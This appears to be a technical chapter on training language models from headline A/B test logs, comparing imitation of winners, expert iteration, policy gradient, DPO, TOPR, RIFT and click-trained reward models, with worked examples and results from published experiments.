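In on-policy distillation, a student model trains on its own outputs with feedback from a teacher model, and here too the student can fail to match its teacher exactly. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) followed two students as they learned simulated household tasks described in text. At their peak, both solved 57 per cent of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, while the teachers solved 16 and 5 per cent of them. In one example, the student had to heat an apple. Its probability of going to the microwave rose from almost zero to 0.87, which fixed its main mistake. By then, its probability of correctly heating the apple once there had fallen only from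 0.82 to 0.58, whereas an exact copy of the teacher would have had a probability of 0.076. For a while, the student had learned the teacher's strengths without losing its own.

Errors that student and teacher share are again the hardest to avoid. In *ErrOPD* (2026), students that already made a certain error in at least 0.11 per cent of their outputs soon made it at least half as often as the teacher, while a student that had never made it did not pick it up.

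### Combining what different experts know

Voting assumes that every expert can answer the same question. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two other ways for an imitator to beat each of its sources, and test all three on invented facts, which the models could not have seen in earlier training. They built a network of about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, linked by 54,500 facts, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about them.

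*Skill denoising* is the vote described above, and it requires experts to make independent errors. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs from these experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

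*Skill selection* applies when experts know different things and write mostly about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that an imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on prompt $x$ and $g(a|x)$ is the chance that a text on $x$ came from $a$. In words, the better expert on a subject must tend to write more about it.

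Consider a publisher with two writers. One gets a CTR of 3 per cent on science articles and 1 per cent on politics, and the other gets the reverse. The site runs equal numbers of both kinds of article, so either writer working alone would average 2 per cent. If each writes 90 per cent of the headlines in their stronger field, the log averages $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$ per cent. An imitator of the log also gets 2.8 per cent, which beats the 2 per cent either writer would average alone, with no change of sampling temperature. The ceiling still holds for the log as a whole, because the imitator does no better than the log's average.

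In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and varied how closely experts kept to their own areas. Even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, the model was nearly perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they rarely wrote outside their fields. This can work even where non-experts share a misconception, provided they seldom write about it.

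*Skill generalisation* is the most ambitious of the three, because no expert knows the answer. One expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay and another which award that writer won, but neither could name the award won by the film's screenwriter. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to connect the two facts if its training data contain enough combined questions that individual experts could answer, because a general rule for combining facts is then simpler than memorising each combination.

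They trained a larger, billion-parameter model on 6 million paragraphs and 80,000 such combined facts. It had learned nearly all the individual facts, but it correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that crossed expert boundaries, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. Rewriting the paragraphs in more varied ways raised this to 37 per cent. When the model could write out the intermediate answer first, it got over 60 per cent. This splits the problem into two questions that some expert can answer, so most of that gain comes from skill selection.

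Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy leaves out the discovery of new skills. Each of the three experiments requires only what the experts' knowledge already implies.

### Repeated rounds

A laboratory can also collect new data instead of relying on a fixed log. In *expert iteration*, it samples new texts from the trained generator, measures their outcomes, retrains on the winners and repeats. In the four-output example, suppose each round draws pairs from the current generator, tests both outputs with unlimited views and trains a perfect imitator on the winners. A second-round winner is the best of two first-round winners, and so the best of four original draws. After $t$ rounds, the distribution is the same as from keeping the best of $2^t$ draws from the original log.

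| Rounds | Share of A / B / C / D | Average CTR | Likeliest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10% | 2.00% | A (1%) |
| 1 | 16 / 33 / 32 / 19% | 2.54% | B (2%) |
| 2 | 3 / 21 / 42 / 34% | 3.08% | C (3%) |
| 3 | 0 / 6 / 37 / 57% | 3.51% | D (4%) |

An imitator of the first winners can't be expected to average more than 2.54 per cent, and the second round does so only because readers have judged a new set of texts. If the laboratory retrained on the generator's samples without measuring them, the average would stay there at best, and the texts would probably grow more alike. According to *No Model Required* (2026), Guo and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated fine-tuning of this kind reduces variety in sentence structure fastest and affects creative tasks most.

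Repeated rounds of pairs need fewer measurements than choosing the best of many drafts at once. If every round is the same size, three rounds take six measured drafts for each text in the final training set, while choosing the best of eight takes eight. Six rounds take 12, while choosing the best of 64 takes 64. At the fracking test's number of views per headline, 12 drafts need about 32,000 views and 64 need some 170,000. Repeated rounds take longer, though, because each has to wait for readers. A laboratory can avoid the wait by replacing readers with a scorer such as Jung and An's click-trained model, but the generator then learns the scorer's mistakes too.

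Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out where such a loop ends up. In their model, people see $K$ samples and pick one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, so better samples usually win but not always. After perfect retraining, the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

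where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first generator could reach. The guaranteed gain depends on how much the samples differ in quality, so it shrinks as the generator settles on good ones. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the best outputs the first generator could already produce, and that all differences in reward between its outputs disappear. They also show that with very large $K$, $t$ rounds give the same distribution as reward optimisation with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$. Repeated imitation and reward optimisation are therefore closer than their training losses suggest.

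In the example, the loop still can't pass 4 per cent. But a real language model gives almost every text some probability, so the fifth headline, E, might turn up eventually. If the model wrote E once in a million drafts and E beat everything else, E's share of the drafts would roughly double each round and reach one half after about 20 rounds. The difficulty is getting E to appear in the first place, since a round of 10,000 drafts for that article has only a 1 per cent chance of containing it.

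Experiments in which software checks the outputs show a similar slowdown. *OptProver* (2026) applied expert iteration to formal mathematical proofs and got its largest improvement in the first round. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trained models to shorten proofs, expert iteration kept the outputs more varied and gave better results when the user could take the best of 32 attempts, while reinforcement learning was better for a single attempt. A publisher who tests several headlines may care more about the best-of-32 result, and one who publishes without testing will care about the single-attempt result.

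Readers are noisier judges than a proof checker. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that expected reward still rises when the people choosing among outputs have different tastes, under conditions that include the first generator being able to produce the best outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that some bad choices do no lasting harm, but that choices that go against users' preferences can make the reward oscillate instead of settling at its maximum.

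In marketing, firms already have most parts of the loop. One method in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) runs the loop once, training a model on the product title with the highest CTR in each live test. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) repeats the writing step without retraining. It gives a model the best version so far, along with critiques drawn from past results, and asks for five new versions that might do better.

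### Headlines and persuasion have no single right answer

The case for voting is weakest when many different outputs can succeed. A thousand writers given the same article would probably produce a thousand different headlines, so no complete headline would have a majority. Greedy decoding instead picks the most likely token at each step, which is like voting on one token at a time. The result tends to follow the most common openings and phrases, which are common partly because writers like them.

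The table of repeated rounds shows how this can mislead. After one round, the most common winner is B, the second-worst output. D wins far more of its comparisons, but the writers produced B three times as often. Greedy decoding at that point would give a CTR of 2 per cent, compared with 2.54 per cent for ordinary sampling. After three rounds, D is the most likely output and greedy decoding gives the full 4 per cent. A publisher could check for this cheaply by testing the same generator at two temperatures on real readers.

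Skill selection probably carries over better, because filtering by outcome can create the correlation it depends on. Suppose the science and politics writers each draft a headline for every article. Each writes half the log in both fields, so an imitator of the whole log gets 2 per cent. With enough views, the science writer wins the science tests and the politics writer wins the politics tests, so an imitator of the winners gets 3 per cent. The same applies to persuasion. If a study assigns persuaders to people at random, the log contains no link between a persuader's strengths and the people they talk to. Keeping only the conversations that changed someone's mind creates some of that link, but the imitator can use it only if the prompt or the conversation reveals what kind of person it is addressing.

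Readers also disagree with each other, so no single style is best for all of them. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of repeated rounds to two groups with different tastes, where one group makes the pick with probability $q$ and the other with probability $1-q$. If neither group much likes the other's favourites, the generator settles on a mixture in which the first group's favourites make up a share of about $q$.

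An ordinary headline test works differently because the winner is chosen by total clicks from all readers. The larger or more click-prone group can then decide every test, and repeated rounds would remove the other group's style. The mixture that Falahati and colleagues describe would arise if different tests reached different audiences, for example through separate newsletters. If the tests were split 60/40 between the two audiences, ordinary sampling would produce their preferred styles in about that proportion, while greedy decoding would tend to give everyone the majority's style. Naming the audience in the prompt would let the generator learn both styles and when to use each, if the log records who saw which headline.

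## What losing variants contain and how training can use them

Imitating only the winners ignores the losing variants, which help explain why the winners won. A feature that is just as common among the losers can't be the reason.

### Common words and winning words

In a made-up log of headline pairs, "free" appears in 60 per cent of both winners and losers, while "new" appears in 20 per cent of winners and 5 per cent of losers. Anyone who read only the winners would think "free" was the stronger word, and a generator that imitated them perfectly would use it three times as often as "new".

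Comparing the headlines within each pair gives the opposite result. If the words occur independently in the two headlines of a pair, only the winner has "new" in 0.20 × 0.95 = 19 per cent of pairs, and only the loser has it in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4 per cent. So when just one headline has the word, that headline wins 19 times out of 23 (83 per cent). For "free", both figures are 0.60 × 0.40 = 24 per cent, so the headline with the word wins half the time. A Bradley–Terry model that gave each word its own score would give "new" a score of ln(19/4) = 1.56 and "free" a score of zero.

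How much an imitator loses here depends on where it starts. Across the whole log, "free" appears in 60 per cent of headlines and "new" in 12.5 per cent. If a generator already imitates the whole log, further training on the winners would leave its use of "free" unchanged and raise "new" to 20 per cent. This change reflects the difference between winners and losers because the generator has already trained on both. A general-purpose model that rarely writes either word would mostly learn to write "free". In both cases, imitation raises "new" no higher than 20 per cent, whereas a method that compares winners with losers can keep raising it.

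The comparison is also limited because a headline test randomises which readers see each headline, but not which words the headline contains. The word "new" might tend to occur in shorter headlines or in those of a better writer.

### Luck, wrong labels and the size of a win

Part of a winner's measured CTR is luck. If four headlines all have a true CTR of 1.5 per cent and each gets 2,700 views, each measured rate has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, and the highest of the four will average about 1.74 per cent. A log of only the winners would record this inflated rate. An analyst needs all four results to see that the rates differ by about as much as chance would produce, and to lower the estimate for the winner accordingly.

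Luck also produces wrong labels. In the four-output example, the winners of random pairs average 2.54 per cent and the losers 1.46 per cent, equally far from the log's 2.0. If only a fraction $q$ of the labels is right, imitating the labelled winners gives

$$2.54\,q + 1.46\,(1-q) = 2.0 + 0.54\,(2q-1)$$

If a fraction $q$ of the labels are right, the gain from imitation is multiplied by $2q-1$. It falls by half when three labels in four are right, and to zero when only half are. More data won't help, because the proportion of wrongly labelled losers in the training set stays the same. These errors do less harm to a reward model. If the training data compare D with C many times, D still wins most of the comparisons even when a quarter of the labels are wrong, so with enough data the model can rank the outputs correctly.

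The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in every pair, so it overstates the damage in click data, where most errors are between nearly equal headlines. If the rates measured in the fracking test were the true rates, a repeat with the same number of views would put the Yoko Ono headline ahead of the runner-up about 97 per cent of the time. It would put the second headline ahead of the third only about 77 per cent of the time, but confusing those two does very little harm.

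A win label also leaves out the size of the win, and repeating the test only partly recovers it. With 2,700 views each, D would beat C in about 98 tests out of 100 and A almost every time, even though its lead over A is three times its lead over C. More views make the label more reliable but even less informative about the size of the lead. A laboratory that only wants the best output needs only the order, but one that has to weigh extra clicks against a KL penalty needs to know the number of extra clicks.

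### Why fresh samples can make losers unnecessary

There is a good argument that a laboratory can do without losers if it keeps drawing new samples. The basic method of reward optimisation, called policy gradient or REINFORCE, samples outputs from the current generator and changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward and $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the change in the weights that most increases the log-probability of $y$. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, every loser's term is zero. What remains is the imitation update on the winners, so in expectation the two methods do the same thing.

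This update still makes losers less likely. If the current generator has the example's logged probabilities, and C and D count as wins, the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) change in expectation by −0.12 for A, −0.09 for B, +0.14 for C and +0.07 for D.

Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from every reward gives losers an explicit negative reward. It leaves the expected update unchanged because

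$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Using a baseline of $b = 0.3$, the average reward in this case, reduces the variance of a single-sample update from 0.243 to 0.132, summed over the four logits. The laboratory then needs a little over half as many samples for the same precision. On this argument, losing variants make training more efficient but don't change its end result.

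The argument holds only if labels stay fixed. A maths answer is right or wrong regardless of what else the model writes, but whether a headline wins depends on its rivals. If the generator also writes the rivals, they improve as it does, so a headline that wins early in training may lose later.

### Why old data are different

The argument also depends on sampling from the current generator. If the samples come from an old log with distribution $\mu$, the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is $-\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ instead of zero, so a baseline changes the outcome of training as well as the variance. Le Roux and colleagues show that a negative baseline pulls the generator towards the log and a positive one pushes it away. Subtracting a baseline of −1 from rewards of +1 and −1 gives 2 and 0, so discarding the losers is equivalent to choosing a baseline that holds the generator close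 to its old data.

The example shows how much this can matter. Each output has a fixed chance of winning, taken from the earlier table of random pairs: 0.20 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.80 for C and 0.95 for D. The generator then trains on the same log until it stops changing, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, minus a baseline.

| Baseline | Final share of A / B / C / D | Average CTR |
|---|---|---|
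| 0 (winners only) | 16 / 33 / 32 / 19% | 2.54% |
| 0.1 | 10 / 34 / 35 / 21% | 2.68% |
| 0.2 | 0 / 35 / 40 / 25% | 2.90% |
| 0.3 | training never settles | – |

With fresh samples, the expected update would be the same in all four rows, and training would continue until the generator always produced D, with a CTR of 4 per cent. With the old log, using the losers as well means the result can exceed the average of the winners, because the generator isn't just imitating them. But at a baseline of 0.3, A's average reward is negative, and the loss has no minimum.

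### Why pushing probabilities down can wreck a model

The problem arises for any loss that multiplies log-probabilities by signed rewards:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\log\pi(y)\big]$$

If $r$ is negative, the loss falls without limit as $\pi(y)$ approaches zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *RIFT* that its slope with respect to the probability grows in proportion to $1/\pi$. For a reward of −1, the slope is 10 at a probability of 0.1 and 1,000 at a probability of 0.001. The gradient on the text's logit doesn't grow like this, but it doesn't shrink towards zero either, so training keeps suppressing a text long after the generator has stopped writing it.

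This would be harmless in a table of four separate outputs, where A's logit would keep falling and the other three would settle. But a language model computes the probability of every text from the same weights, so continually lowering one text's probability disturbs the others too. Fresh sampling limits this effect, because a text that the generator no longer writes no longer appears in its training data.

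Le Roux and colleagues saw the collapse in practice. They used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to generate 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems, and gave right answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. They trained the model on this fixed set without a KL penalty. Plain policy gradient did well at first, but by the end the great majority of the model's outputs were degenerate.

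Importance sampling, a standard correction for old data, multiplies each update by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. In theory this gives the right expected update, but a few very large ratios can dominate training. In the main experiment, it did as well as Le Roux and colleagues' method. In a harsher test, with 60 per cent wrong answers and a much looser limit on the size of each update, 31 per cent of the model's solutions were invalid after training, up from 12 per cent before.

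### How DPO, TOPR and RIFT limit the push

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, without a separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The reference model is usually the generator before training. The margin $m$ measures how much the winner has gained on the loser since then. (The optimum that this loss aims at belongs with learned rewards in the next section.) Its gradient is

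$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's with equal weight, and that weight shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. With $\beta = 1$, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 once the winner's probability has doubled and the loser's has halved.

The loss depends only on the margin, so the winner can become less likely as long as the loser falls further, as Le Roux and colleagues point out. Suppose that C is the winner in the example and A is the loser. If C falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and A from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss with $\beta = 1$ drops from 0.69 to 0.41, even though the generator now writes C half as often. The 0.4 of probability lost by A and C goes to other outputs, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on which ones. In a real model, these could be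 texts nobody has tested.

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), from Le Roux and colleagues, applies the ordinary imitation update to winners. For losers, it multiplies the update by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, capped at one, where $\pi(y)$ is the variant's probability under the current generator and $\mu(y)$ is its probability when it was logged. A loser that is now a tenth as likely as when it was logged gets a tenth of the update. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this taper keeps the training objective from diverging to infinity, which can happen whenever the weight on losers has a lower bound above zero.

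RIFT keeps the logarithm for winners but uses the plain probability for losers, so each loser adds $-r(y)\,\pi(y)$ to the loss. This term is bounded because a probability can't fall below zero.

The methods differ in how quickly they stop pushing down a loser's logit as its probability falls. The table shows the remaining push as a share of its initial strength, for a text that starts with a very small probability. The DPO figures hold the winner's probability constant.

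| Loser's probability compared with the start | Plain signed loss | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | TOPR and RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100% | 89% | 18% | 10% |
| One thousandth | 100% | 67% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

TOPR and RIFT share a column because their loser updates both use the gradient of $\pi(y)$. TOPR divides it by $\mu(y)$ and RIFT does not, which matters for long texts. A 20-token headline in which each token has a probability of one half has an overall probability of about one in a million, and a full maths solution is far less likely still. If $\pi(y)$ in RIFT's formula is the probability of the whole text, its loser term is close to zero from the start. In TOPR, dividing by the equally small $\mu(y)$ cancels this out.

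But TOPR requires $\mu(y)$, the probability that the source would produce the text. This is easy to compute when the source is an earlier version of the model, the only case Le Roux and colleagues tested. They expect numerical difficulties with other sources. Nobody knows the probability that Upworthy's writers would come up with a given headline. A publisher could train a model to imitate the whole log and use its probabilities instead, but errors in those estimates would change how much weight training gives each loser.

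### Tests with fresh samples

If losers matter mainly when data are old, removing them should do little harm in training that keeps drawing new samples. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, using maths problems with answers that software can check. In each round, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. Their simplest method, RAFT, is a form of expert iteration that fine-tunes the model on the correct answers and repeats. RAFT++ also trains only on correct answers, but corrects for the model's changes within a round and limits the size of each update.

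Among the methods that use wrong answers, Reinforce is plain policy gradient with rewards of 1 and −1. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. Iterative DPO forms new pairs in every round. The scores are accuracies averaged over three maths benchmarks.

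| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ comes within 0.2 and 0.8 points of GRPO, gaps small enough that another training run could reverse them. For the Llama model, Reinforce does worse than either winner-only method, so using wrong answers carelessly can be worse than discarding them.

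Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to the problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. In their ablation on the Llama model, "Remove all wrong" gave the largest improvement in reward. This variant drops problems with no correct sampled answer but keeps the wrong answers to all other problems. If each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and there is no baseline, training on a problem whose four sampled answers are all wrong makes those answers less likely without giving the model a correct one to learn from.

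GRPO avoids this automatically. It subtracts the problem's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. With one right answer out of four, the right one gets a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 each. When all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on training. Plain Reinforce scored 56.4 and 28.5 per cent, level with GRPO, when problems with all answers wrong and problems with all answers right were both dropped.

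Wrong answers did help to keep the outputs varied. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but the entropy of its outputs fell quickly, its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. This is consistent with the gradient equivalence, which covers only the expected value of a single update on fresh samples, whereas all of these methods take more than one step per batch. Xiong and colleagues also found that a looser upper limit on updates, which kept entropy higher, improved the later stages of RAFT++. Some of the benefit of training on wrong answers may therefore be available without using them.

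### Tests on fixed data

Training on a fixed set of answers is closer to what a firm with an old log can do. Liu and colleagues had each of three models write eight answers per problem to 3,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and separately to 4,000 from NuminaMath. RIFT trained on all the answers, with rewards of +1 for correct ones and −0.2 for wrong ones. The winner-only method, rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), trained on just the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of training problems with both right and wrong answers.

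| Model and training problems | RFT | RIFT | Problems with mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 25.6% | 37.0% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 45.8% | 48.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 42.4% | 44.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 35.9% | 37.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 45.4% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 39.0% | 42.9% | 86.6% |

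RIFT is ahead in all six cases, and the two largest gains come where the most problems had both right and wrong answers. We would expect this if the contrast between the two is useful. Every headline test with a real difference between variants provides the same kind of contrast.

But Liu and colleagues trained RFT with a learning rate five times RIFT's, which could explain some or all of the difference between them. When they changed RIFT's penalty for wrong answers from −0.2 to −0.8, average scores stayed between 36.8 and 37.5 per cent. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the loser term may also be too small to matter, as the formula suggests for long texts.

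Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. RIFT averaged 33.2 per cent on three benchmarks and DPO 31.4 per cent. They attribute the smaller gain to noisier labels. They didn't include a winner-only method, so we can't tell from this test what the losing responses added.

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of training a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 66,208 of its own answers to 2,069 problems. Before training, the model averaged 66.1 per cent over three maths tests and a programming test. RFT lowered this to 64.6 per cent, DPO left it at 65.8 and TOPR raised it to 67.1. Here too the winner-only method, RFT, had a higher learning rate, three times that of the others. Yang and colleagues suggest another reason for its decline: the model had probably already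 learned from better answers to many of the same problems, and RFT replaced them with the model's own weaker ones.

The best mix of right and wrong answers may contain far more wrong ones than a typical filter would allow. Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline in TOPR, which changes the relative weight of the two. If a share $p$ of the answers is right and the baseline is $c$, the effective share is

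$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)\,c}$$

With half the answers right and a baseline of 0.7, right answers make up an effective 15 per cent. Accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10 to 20 per cent on both GSM8K and MATH, and on GSM8K it fell markedly above 50 per cent. In another experiment, the training set contained only one right answer per problem, from 64 attempts, and the rest were wrong. Over repeated rounds, this method reached 79.6 per cent on GSM8K, against 75.4 per cent for a random selection. It helped less on the harder MATH problems in early rounds, when right answers were scarce.

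A test of four headlines has one winner, so its winning share of 25 per cent is close to this range. But a losing headline is only somewhat less effective than the winner, while a wrong answer is worth nothing, so the best weight for losing headlines could be quite different.

### What losers do at different stages of training

Most of these experiments compare only final scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tried to measure what winners and losers each contribute during training in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They took responses from the fully trained model and calculated, for each saved earlier version, whether the update from the winners would make those responses more likely. They did the same separately for the update from the losers.

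When DPO was trained on a fixed set of preferences, most of the effect on prompts like those in training came from the winners. On related prompts from another dataset, the winners moved the model towards its endpoints early on while the losers held it back, and later these roles reversed. Removing the losers early or the winners late lowered the model's win rate, so this restraint also seems useful. If the pattern holds for headlines, losers could matter most for articles unlike those in the log.

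In PPO and GRPO, which use fresh samples, by contrast, the winners steadily moved the model towards its endpoints while the losers pushed it away, so the combined update was close to neutral. Wang and colleagues think the losers keep the model exploring alternatives. Their explanation fits the rapid loss of variety that Xiong and colleagues saw in winner-only training, though a push away from the endpoints doesn't in itself show that the model is finding anything better.

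Wang and colleagues then changed the weight on losers during training. Their version of DPO starts with the winners alone and shifts gradually to the losers alone. For PPO and GRPO, they tried lowering the losers' weight periodically, holding it fixed, or raising it as the model solved more problems. The adjusted methods scored higher on average than the standard ones in every setting, over three training runs each. The schedules give the new methods more settings to tune, although Wang and colleagues chose these on separate validation data.

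### What models learn from wrong answers alone

A response with a wrong final answer can still contain much that is right. Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model to imitate each of two sets of 19,000 responses to the same problems, one with only correct final answers and the other with only wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition exam, the model trained on correct answers scored 52.8 per cent and the one trained on wrong answers scored 41.7 per cent. The developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 10.0 per cent. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 39.4, 34.0 and 13.3 per cent, in the same order.

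Both sets came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner than the model being trained. The weaker model could therefore learn to check its work and try other approaches, even from R1's failed attempts. Wrong answers in general may not be good examples to imitate, but the result shows that a single label for a long text can be misleading, because training a model to make a whole failed solution less likely also makes its good steps less likely.

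Yang and colleagues addressed this by having a language model and a separate step-scoring model judge each step of the wrong answers. Steps that both models judged correct contained 22 per cent of the tokens (26 million of 118 million). Halving the penalty on those tokens raised the average score from 67.4 to 68.5 per cent. A headline is too short to benefit much from this method, but a persuasion dialogue that changed nobody's mind may still contain several good replies.

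Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used wrong answers as a contrast instead. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong answers, then scored each option by the difference between the two log-likelihoods. This compares whole answers in the way the pairs compare "free" and "new". If the winners and losers are the two sources, "free" scores ln(0.60/0.60) = 0 and "new" scores ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39, so whatever the two groups have in common cancels out.

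With Mistral-7B, an open model, accuracy on a set of school science questions was 60.0 per cent before training, 66.3 per cent after training on correct answers and 81.2 per cent after training on the contrast between correct and wrong answers. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the figures were 83.2, 84.7 and 96.3 per cent. Most of the improvement on the science questions came abruptly as the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 256, with nearly 15 points added between 64 and 128. Replacing the copy trained on correct answers with the original model made little difference.

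Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge, since a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught it much science. Some of the gain may have a simpler explanation. People and programs tend to invent wrong options in a recognisable style, which the second copy could have learned to spot. The experiment also tests choosing between given options, not writing. Neither copy was trained by pushing probabilities down, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether a generator would still work after such training.

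Wrong answers helped most when they were options from the same question. Random text from an unrelated test helped less but still brought accuracy to about 70 per cent. Losing headlines are mostly near-misses, like wrong options from the same question, because capable writers drafted them for the same article. They may be more useful than deliberately bad examples, although headlines lack the definite correct answer that maths and science questions have. A shopping platform's live test, described with the other click results, examined this with real customers.

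## What a learned reward adds

DPO, TOPR and RIFT use the losing variants to train the generator directly. The alternative is to fit a reward model to the winners and losers first, then train the generator on its scores. The generator will learn to raise the score even where the score is wrong, so the result depends heavily on how the laboratory fits the reward model.

### Fitting a score to clicks

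The simplest method is pointwise regression. The model reads one variant at a time and learns to predict its measured click rate with a small squared error. For the test of A, B and C, the targets are 1, 2 and 3 per cent. Unless the trainer adds weights, a rate measured on 200 views counts as much as one measured on 20,000. The trainer has to subtract each test's average rate from the targets to keep the article's popularity out of the score.

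The Bradley–Terry loss needs no such correction, because it compares variants for the same article, but it ignores the size of each win. Jung and An keep the counts instead. If headline $j$ in test $i$ had $n_{ij}$ views and $c_{ij}$ clicks, their training maximises the binomial log-likelihood

$$\sum_{i,j} \Big[c_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (n_{ij}-c_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\Big], \qquad p_{ij}=\sigma(\alpha_i+\ell_{ij})$$

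The language model's input is a headline and a question about whether the reader would click on it. The score $\ell_{ij}$ is the model's logit for "click" minus its logit for "skip". For each test, the software finds the appeal term $\alpha_i$ that makes the predicted clicks add up to the actual total. Headlines with more views automatically carry more weight.

With unlimited views, this method would give A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0.70, 1.12 and 1.42, with A set to zero. The gaps between scores are differences in the log-odds of a click, so D leads C by 0.30. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the winners of real tests would measure that lead on a different scale. D beat C in 98 of 100 tests with 2,700 views per headline, which corresponds to a lead of $\ln(98/2) = 3.9$. Larger tests would increase this lead even with the same headlines and readers.

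### How often the scores are right

Jung and An trained on Upworthy tests from before October 2014 and evaluated on later ones. When they prompted Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to choose which headline it would click, it picked the winner in 53.7 per cent of pairs. Training the same model on clicks raised this to 86.5 per cent. The trained version takes all the headlines for an article together and is trained to match each one's share of the click rates. The table compares it with the other methods. The last column gives the share of tests in which the highest-scoring headline also had the highest click rate.

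| Method | Correct pairs | Correct top headline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 25.1% |
| 8B model, asked | 53.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% | – |
| 8B model, regression on click rates | 82.7% | 43.4% |
| 8B model, winners of pairs | 85.5% | 45.4% |
| 8B model, click shares | 86.5% | 46.1% |
| 8B model, binomial fit | 87.4% | 47.0% |

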